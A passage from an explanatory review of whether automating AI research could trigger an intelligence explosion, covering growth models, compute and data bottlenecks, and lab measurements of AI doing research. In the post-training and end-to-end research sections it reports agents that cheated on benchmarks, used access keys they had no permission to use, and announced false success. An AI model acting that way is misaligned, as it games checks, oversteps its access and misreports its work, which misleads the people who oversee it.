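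Chan and colleagues apply the model to this case by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they admit is questionable. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a somewhat cleverer one is worth. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, each gain in ability adds more to the workforce than the model assumes, and the true r is higher. But if doubling training efficiency improves research ability only slightly, the true r is lower.

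Running costs may also be falling faster than training costs. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of getting a given level of performance from a language model has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of the drop comes from cheaper hardware, but a substantial part comes from software. A workforce of AI researchers that grew that quickly could offset much steeper diminishing returns than the estimates allow for, provided the researchers were already good enough to be worth copying.

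Extrapolation adds to the uncertainty. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would involve a workforce growing by orders of magnitude within a few years. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the quality of existing software limits how much a sudden, large increase in researchers can achieve. His version avoids the absurd result that unlimited labour brings unlimited progress at once, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is even harder to fit to data.

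The estimates for a fixed supply of chips therefore run from about 0.4 (Ho and Whitfill's lowest central value divided by three) to 2 (the top of Forethought's range). Better statistics on past papers are unlikely to narrow this range much, because research labour has never grown quickly while compute stood still. Ho and Whitfill propose creating these conditions on a small scale by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software. They doubt this would settle the matter, because testing whether the improvements work in the largest models takes as much compute as training one, and few organisations have that much.

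## Could compute, data or slow steps cap the growth?

Floridi's objection is much simpler than the economists'. Growth that looks exponential is often the first part of an S-curve, which steepens for a while and then levels off. He illustrates this with The Economist's spoof about turkeys, which had been doubling in weight about every 72 years. At that rate, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the Earth within 6,000.

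AI must level off too, and few people who model an intelligence explosion disagree. The dispute is about when that will happen and how capable AI will be by then. The S-curve doesn't answer either question, because its early part looks almost the same whatever the ceiling. On a standard logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is still 99% of its original value at 1% of the ceiling, and it falls to half only at the halfway point.

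The effect of a ceiling on software improvement depends on its height. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI progress becomes ten times as fast by the time the software is about 350 times better. A ceiling at 100 times today's level would prevent that speedup, while one at 100,000 times would hardly affect it.

Ord lists several possible limits on the growth. Even a perfect reasoner would need to do experiments and would struggle to predict chaotic systems. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Growth could also stop much earlier because of some weakness in the system that started it. Floridi's argument is compatible with all of these limits.

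### More researchers, the same chips

A company that automates its research gains a huge workforce quickly, but it doesn't gain chips to run the new researchers' experiments. How much this matters depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, researchers who are short of compute can make up for it by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully. If they are complements, like bus drivers and buses, extra researchers achieve little without extra compute.

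Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like one driver per bus.

Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and a lab gets a million times as many researchers but no new chips. In the economists' usual formula, if σ is 2, the lab's research effort rises about 250,000-fold. If σ is 0.5, the effort nearly doubles, and no number of extra researchers could raise it beyond double. The loop would then stall unless software progress could already speed up with a fixed human workforce, which hardly anyone believes.

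Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. A company that responds to cheaper compute by using much more of it per employee is treating compute and labour as substitutes. They had 27 observations, one for each company in each year with data.

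When they measured compute as raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

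The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so much that an experiment near their size became more expensive. Companies spent a rising share of their research budgets on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, this suggests they were substituting it for researchers' labor, but if each useful experiment was getting more expensive, it suggests they couldn't replace experiments with more labor.

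The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions, and their data are too weak to settle the question. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That implies the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of this. The first estimate is also insecure, since σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of compute another way.

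AI systems might be better than human researchers at predicting a large model's behaviour from a small one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off improvement in this skill multiplies the number of useful experiments only once, so the skill would have to keep improving to remove the bottleneck.

Some research also has to happen in order. If each of ten month-long experiments depends on the result of the one before, they take ten months even with a million researchers. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses this kind of limit.

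### Gains that appear only in large training runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on how much small experiments can reveal. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance.

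Most of the changes improved training efficiency by a factor of less than two. Together they improved it 7.9 times, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain a gain of less than 100 times in small models.

Much of the remaining efficiency gain seems to appear only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and only a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. They extended this trend to the size of training runs typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated that the switch to transformers had made training 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and the amount of training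 text contributed another factor of 3.7.

Including the smaller improvements, the total gain is about 3,360 times. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms. For very small models, the gain over the same period might be only about 20 times, less than the gain from a decade of Moore's law.

The figure of 352 rests on a long extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), while leading models have many thousands of times more. Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap. But the advantage was growing within the range the researchers tested.

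If future discoveries are like the transformer, a lab with a fixed stock of chips won't be able to train models large enough to get the full benefit. It may also never notice such a discovery, because a design that would be far better at a hundred times the scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured speed of progress depends on what researchers compare new models with. If ever-larger models all use the same mixture-of-experts design, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, even though nobody has invented anything new. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth is zero. Past efficiency growth may therefore partly reflect larger training runs, which adds to the doubt about estimates of r, the returns to research effort.

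Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress is wrong for this reason, but they explain the pattern differently. Companies may have discovered algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If their supply of chips had been fixed, they would have looked for algorithms that made better use of small training runs, as some university researchers do. An automated lab could redirect its research in the same way. This is plausible, but the leading companies have kept buying chips, so we can't tell from their history how well it would work.

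### Data, and the work that only people can do

Models also need data to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", such as filtering out bad text and building better exercises for models to practise on. Filtering is probably a one-time gain, but exercises are more promising because AI systems could help create them.

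That works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Ord thinks that in fields without such a check, performance might level off even with unlimited compute. Training data also contain little of what people know but can't put into words. But Ho and colleagues concluded that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious.

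People may be another bottleneck. Thorstad's tenfold limit, for a program with a tenth of its work stuck at the old speed, assumes that the slow tasks stay in fixed proportion to the rest. In Tadepalli's model, a lab can partly compensate by doing more of the work that AI is good at. Tadepalli sets σ, which measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, at 0.61, the value in the GATE model. The table shows how far research effort could then rise if AI labour were unlimited.

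| Share of research work that only people can do | Maximum gain with no substitution | Maximum gain with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

Thorstad's limit therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how flexible research is. The limit also rises whenever AI takes over more of the work, so the key factor is how fast the human share shrinks.

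To estimate this, Tadepalli used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more compute.

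For progress to keep accelerating with fixed chips and staff, two ratios must both be above 1. The ratio for taking over human tasks is 3.45, but the ratio for efficiency, which determines how many automated researchers the chips can support, is only 1.07. Tadepalli varied the inputs to reflect the uncertainty in the evidence, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. This percentage depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it should not be read as the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of cases.

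So the shrinking human share looks like a smaller obstacle than the cost of running AI researchers. But METR's tasks may be a poor guide to how well AI makes judgements such as which line of research to pursue for a year. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck could apply even in the favourable half of the simulations.

### Generation time

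Most models of the loop treat progress as continuous, as if every improvement immediately sped up the search for the next one. Ord points out that real improvement comes in rounds. Someone has to find a better training method, train a new system and put it to work before it can help find the next improvement. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

In Solomonoff's speed explosion, the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ord shows that the shrinking rounds produce the finite-time singularity, and that the size of each improvement hardly matters. The table compares two imaginary labs that start with AI at level 2. The first adds only one level per round, but its rounds shrink as in Solomonoff's model, while the second squares its level in every round and always takes two years to do so.

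| Round | Shrinking rounds: years elapsed | Level | Fixed rounds: years elapsed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 | 256 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 6 | 8 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 12 | 20 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

The first lab passes every finite level before the end of year four. The second lab grows much faster than exponentially, but its level stays finite because it completes a finite number of rounds by any date and each round adds a finite amount.

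A singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement to fit into a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. Rounds that shrink towards zero can still fail this condition if they shrink too slowly. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, a hundred rounds take about five years, a million take about fourteen, and the total keeps growing without limit. The improvements must also add up to more than any fixed limit, though they can get smaller along the way.

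Real generation times almost certainly have a minimum. According to Ord, replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but it soon runs out of improvements to make if the model itself stays the same. If no round could take less than a week, the first lab in the table would hit that limit after seven rounds and then gain only one level a week.

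Ord therefore expects faster-than-exponential growth to be much easier to achieve than a finite-time singularity. Growth could be faster than exponential without reaching the strange ending of Chan and colleagues' example, in which software improves infinitely fast after 19 months. In that example, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days. A more efficient way to run existing models could take effect that quickly, but a new model that takes three months to train could not.

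The absence of a singularity is not very reassuring, though. Suppose each round of improvement makes AI 50% better, and automation cuts the length of a round from six months to two weeks. AI would then become about 38,000 times better each year, up from 2.25 times. The pace would stop rising at that point, but it would already be far beyond anything governments have dealt with.

### From acceleration to a plateau

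Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds of improvement get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, AI approaches some ceiling and growth levels off. This assumes that each round improves AI by about the same percentage until the last phase. If the improvements shrink earlier, the explosion will be smaller.

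Floridi's S-curve is therefore a reasonable description of the whole process, but the explosion would happen before the curve flattened.

It would be hard to tell during the growth itself which phase had begun. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but even if that pattern continued it would not lead to a singularity. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. A value of r above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but r could fall later. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

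The choice of measure can also create a singularity that means very little. Suppose an AI system's success rate on a set of tasks rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. The average number of tasks between mistakes then rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the system becomes perfect at these tasks, its success rate reaches 100%, but the number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite.

Ord thinks METR's task-length measure has a similar weakness. The measured length could become infinite if a system became perfectly reliable at the kind of work in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. This is a reason for caution about Tadepalli's estimate of how fast human tasks are disappearing, because the tasks that remain may not just be longer versions of the ones in the test.

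As with Chalmers's proportionality thesis, whether AI seems to accelerate depends on the scale used to measure capability. But changing the scale often doesn't affect whether AI reaches a singularity, because if a measure of capability goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress could accelerate without the general explosion that Good had in mind. AI could get rapidly better at the narrow skills used to improve AI, such as optimising code, but not at most other work. Broad ability might depend on data that faster algorithms can't replace, such as data on what happens in hospitals or negotiations.

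They think narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. It would also affect mathematics, software and some computer-based science, because answers in those fields are easy to check too. Narrow progress might also become broad. A system optimizing only for a benchmark score could discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

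The other possibility is a growth spurt, in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own training that are easiest to improve and then stalls. For example, if training has two equally expensive stages and AI can help with only one, the total cost can never fall by more than half. Some parts also have little room to improve. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double that share.

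A lab could measure real acceleration during a spurt and still be wrong to extrapolate it. It would help to know whether AI was also improving the parts of the work that it had not helped with before.

### More chips and more money

Nearly all the limits above assume a fixed supply of chips, but the supply is growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, labs would have about five times as much compute by the end of the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example. This would ease a shortage of experiments, although the software in the example improves several hundredfold over the same period.

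AI could also speed up the growth in chips. Better AI can help design them, and revenue from AI can pay for more chips, data and research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of these feedback loops add together. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 fades by itself, but if the economic loops add 0.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. These figures are invented, but they show why an r below 1 wouldn't rule out acceleration over a longer period.

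*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the same idea across the whole economy, with research in each sector helping research in the others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's result about the shrinking human share.

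Ord's objection applies to the word "singularity", because the feedback loops through hardware and the economy have some of the longest generation times. Davidson and colleagues' result is stronger evidence that growth could speed up a great deal within a decade than evidence that it would become infinite.

The economic loop also depends on investors, who fund much of AI companies' growth, so a loss of confidence could slow the loop even while the technology was improving. Local opposition can slow it too. Cunningham and colleagues report that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

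## Can AI systems do AI research?

An intelligence explosion requires AI systems that can do AI research, no matter how many chips a company has. By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and beat people at some well-defined research problems. They were much less reliable at deciding what to work on and judging whether an idea was good.

AI research involves choosing questions, designing experiments, writing code, running and debugging it, and judging the results. A system could be superhuman at three of these and still need people for the other two, so a single figure for how much research AI does can mislead.

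### Writing the code

Many of the available figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Anthropic could trace 80% of merged lines to Claude. That figure is probably too low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

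Line counts don't measure who decided what to build or whether it was worth building. METR (2026) suggests that AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same task. Some of the extra code may also be low-stakes work that people would not have bothered with before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

Code quality has improved too, though Anthropic's evidence for this is mostly opinion. Many of its staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The company also tested an automated Claude reviewer on old code changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People still review code, and Anthropic says they have become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than they can read it.

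### Running and debugging

Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code sessions succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude graded the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly finished the job without corrections.

In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates the work would normally have taken two to three days.

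In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that its agents became more successful at most levels of task difficulty between January and July. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so its figures are least informative about research where it is hard to tell whether something worked.

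Agents seem to have taken over much of the routine troubleshooting at OpenAI. Its researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. But Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

Failures like these matter more in a long project than in a short one. Suppose a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If nobody corrects its mistakes, it will finish the project correctly only about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. A modest gain in reliability could therefore turn an assistant that needs constant checking into one that can work alone. But if there were a few kinds of bug it could never fix, the project would still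 need a person.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

AI does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can measure success. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system, and the faster code must still pass every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was achieving about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

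The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Experts have already worked on Anthropic's real training code for years, so this result doesn't mean Claude can make real training runs 52 times faster. The comparison between the two models is more informative, because both started from the same code.

One important stage of making a new model is post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank et al., 2026) tested whether agents could do this by themselves. It gave each agent a raw model, a benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The agent had to find or create training data, choose a method, run the training and check the results.

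The best agent's models scored 23.2%, while the official versions, which the raw models' developers had post-trained, scored 51.1%. This comparison is unfair in both directions. The agents had only ten hours on one chip, and the developers could use far more. But the developers' versions had to be good at many things, while an agent could concentrate on one benchmark. That focus sometimes helped. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, better than Google's own version.

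Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or generating data with access keys they had found and had no permission to use. An automated lab would have to catch such cheating reliably, or it could build its next model on improvements that didn't exist.

The scores date from March 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, so they probably understate what agents can do now. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that scored higher by organising the agent's work better. One keeps a shared record of useful data and of what earlier attempts have shown, and another makes the agent follow explicit steps for planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo produces many post-training tasks for agents to practise on, so that a model can learn the skill instead of relying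 on a human-designed workflow.

### Research problems in AI safety

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem about whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The floor for the score was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, closing half the gap would mean scoring 70.

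Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97%. In the example, closing 23% would give a score of 64.6 points, and closing 97% would give 79.4. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another.

The agents also worked for much longer, 800 hours in total compared with about 80 for two people working normal hours for a week. Their compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, so a company could afford to repeat the exercise on many problems. A more serious limitation is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

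That August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published a broader test, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

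This is strong evidence that agents can invent useful methods, because the improvement covered ten different failures and the human competition was good. But as "well-characterized" in the title indicates, people had already noticed each failure and worked out how to measure it, which is often the harder part of safety research. Small models also take little compute to test, so the agents could try many ideas and keep the best ones.

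### From an idea to a finished paper

Some systems attempt the whole research process. The AI Scientist, a pipeline from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic collaborators, generates research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper about the results. Nature published an account of it in March 2026.

In 2025, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it, as planned. That paper described a training technique that hadn't helped, and the workshop specialised in negative results. Workshops also accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does. The experiment showed that a machine could produce a competent minor paper, but people had chosen the three submissions, and reviewers scored the other two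 too low for acceptance.

Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had a similar success rate in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026). They made four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper using six AI agents, each responsible for different stages of the work. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author.

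Their account of what went wrong is more useful than the score. When a planned method proved difficult, the agents drifted towards a simpler one. They fell back on tools and datasets familiar from their training, lost track of earlier decisions in long projects and announced success when their experiments had obviously failed. They also lacked specialist knowledge and designed weak experiments.

Four attempts with 2025 models can't show how often agents fail today. Better memory and longer training may already have fixed some of these problems, but Chan and colleagues still list cheating on tasks and misrepresenting completed work among the weaknesses of current systems. An agent that declares success too early is especially troublesome if another agent will build on its result.

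### What does it mean for AI to lead 26% of the work?

Anthropic tried to cover all these activities with one number in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It found that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% in March.

"Leads" here refers to the second-highest level on a scale from Epoch AI that Anthropic used, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At that level, a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while AI does most of the work. Nothing Anthropic measured had reached the top level, where AI needs no human involvement.

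The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic got the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude decided how automated it was.

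The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is striking, but the scale could exaggerate Claude's improvement. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher, so at least 64% was just one level below "leads". If many tasks are close to the line between these levels, a small improvement in Claude could move a large share of the work across it. For the same reason, the figure could jump again soon without a dramatic change in the models' abilities.

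The number also doesn't measure how important the tasks were. A researcher could make the most valuable decision of the month in a brief instruction, such as "find out whether this new training method works at scale," even if Claude then did almost all the work. Another weakness is that Claude graded Claude's work. Outside evaluators could check the grades by assigning levels to a sample of the same tasks. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators and give them access to its internal data.

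OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. It announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

OpenAI classified the text that its researchers' coding agents produced and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence that agents do little of the planning, because a plan might be one paragraph long and the code for it thousands of lines. Even if agents did all of a lab's planning, it could still be a small share of their output.

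### Choosing the next step

To test judgement more directly, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. At each moment, the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

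Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. That is about 17 more wins out of 129, which suggests real progress but is limited evidence.

The 64% comes from moments that Anthropic chose because people had made a poor decision, so even an adviser with no better judgement would probably win more than half the time. The result therefore does not mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

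If half of all research decisions were like the first group and half like the second, the model would win about 42% of the time. It would match the researchers only if roughly two-thirds of their decisions were poor. Nobody knows the real proportion, and many decisions fall somewhere in between, but it would be surprising if experts at a leading company chose poorly that often.

Another limitation of the test is that the judge could see where the researcher's choice had led but had to guess whether the model's suggestion would have worked, because nobody carried it out. A better experiment would run both options and compare the results. That would take more work, though most of the options were small steps in debugging or analysis, and many would be easy to try.

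Even so, the model could already be useful as a second opinion. A researcher could ask for an alternative before every major step without having to accept it, and a few good suggestions could save days of wasted work. But recognising the good suggestions takes the same judgement that the researcher lacked when they took the detour.

### Judging ideas

Choosing between whole research proposals seems to be harder still for AI. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model matched expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

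On 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 matches, only nine more than expected by chance. Newer models haven't clearly improved. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below chance could be bad luck. But these models were far better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, so they should have scored higher if research judgement came automatically with general ability.

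TASTE measures agreement with experts, and experts can be wrong. The estimate of 77% implies that even experts often disagree about which proposal is better. A model could in theory score badly by being right where the experts were wrong, but that is hard to believe of a model that scores no better than chance.

Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work, as judged by experiments rather than opinion. This is compatible with the TASTE results, because predicting whether a method will raise a benchmark score is a narrower task than deciding whether the benchmark matters. A model can learn to make such predictions by studying thousands of past experiments, but there is no comparable record of correct answers about what was worth investigating.

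### Can research do without taste?

Researchers call this kind of judgement "taste", and Cunningham and colleagues say AI progress might remain dependent on human labour because, for example, AI lacks it. Anthropic accepts that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals, but argues that this may not hold back progress much. In its view, breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI is already good at.

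The history of algorithms gives some reason to doubt this. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 to two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training text. If they are right, a lab that could make only small improvements would have missed most of the gain. But building models large enough to benefit from those changes took a great deal of ordinary engineering, and the second change came from systematic experiments of the sort that agents now run well.

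Anthropic also argues that AI can speed up research even if people still make all the important choices, because each person can direct far more work. This is true up to a point, but Thorstad's bottleneck argument applies here too. If choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time, they can direct at most 20 times as many projects until AI begins to help with the choices.

Taste may be less necessary where testing an idea takes little time or compute. An agent with poor judgement can try a hundred ideas on a small model, discard 99 and report the one that worked, much as turkey breeders made progress without understanding genetics. This may partly explain why the agents in the August study did so well. This approach would not work for decisions about the largest models, where one training run can take three months or more and a company can afford very few attempts. Small experiments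 are also least reliable as a guide to those decisions, so human judgement is likely to remain valuable there longest.

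## Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

By late 2026 AI had probably made many AI researchers more productive, but there was much less evidence that AI was improving faster as a result.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to a company figure that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's models improved eight times as fast. One reason faster coding need not speed up progress equally is that coding is only part of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent writing code, 40 waiting for experiments and 20 deciding what to do. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 64 days, so the lab works only about 1.6 times as fast.

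Diminishing returns can also cancel out the gain from faster research. A steady trend in AI progress doesn't show that AI is useless to researchers, because progress might have slowed without it.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers recorded how long the work took, and tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

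The developers had the opposite impression. METR (2026) notes that they overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points on average, so they must have believed it was saving them around a fifth of their time.

The tools of early 2025 are now obsolete, and METR began a second trial that August with newer ones. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

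| Developers | Trial began | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the second trial doesn't establish that AI saved any time. But METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

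METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged developers from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

This problem gets worse as AI improves, because the people who benefit most from AI are the least willing to work without it for an experiment. Most of the evidence from 2026 therefore comes from asking people how much AI helps them, and in the first trial people's own estimates were badly wrong.

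### Speed, value and a fourfold gain

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. To measure speed, it asked how long their tasks would have taken without AI. To measure value, it asked three questions, one of which was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

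The median answer for speed was a threefold gain, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR illustrates the difference with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. If the dashboard would have taken a week by hand and takes an afternoon with AI, the gain in speed is large. But if the researcher would never have spent a week on it, the gain in value is small, because without AI they would only have lacked a dashboard they didn't need.

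A smaller METR study suggests that time savings and gains in value can differ widely. METR (2026) took 5,305 records of coding sessions from seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had actually spent. Yet in the survey, METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

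They may have been more cautious because they knew about the 2025 trial, and METR leans towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. The session records also cover only work that people chose to give to an AI agent, so someone can save a great deal of time on those tasks and still spend most of the week on something else.

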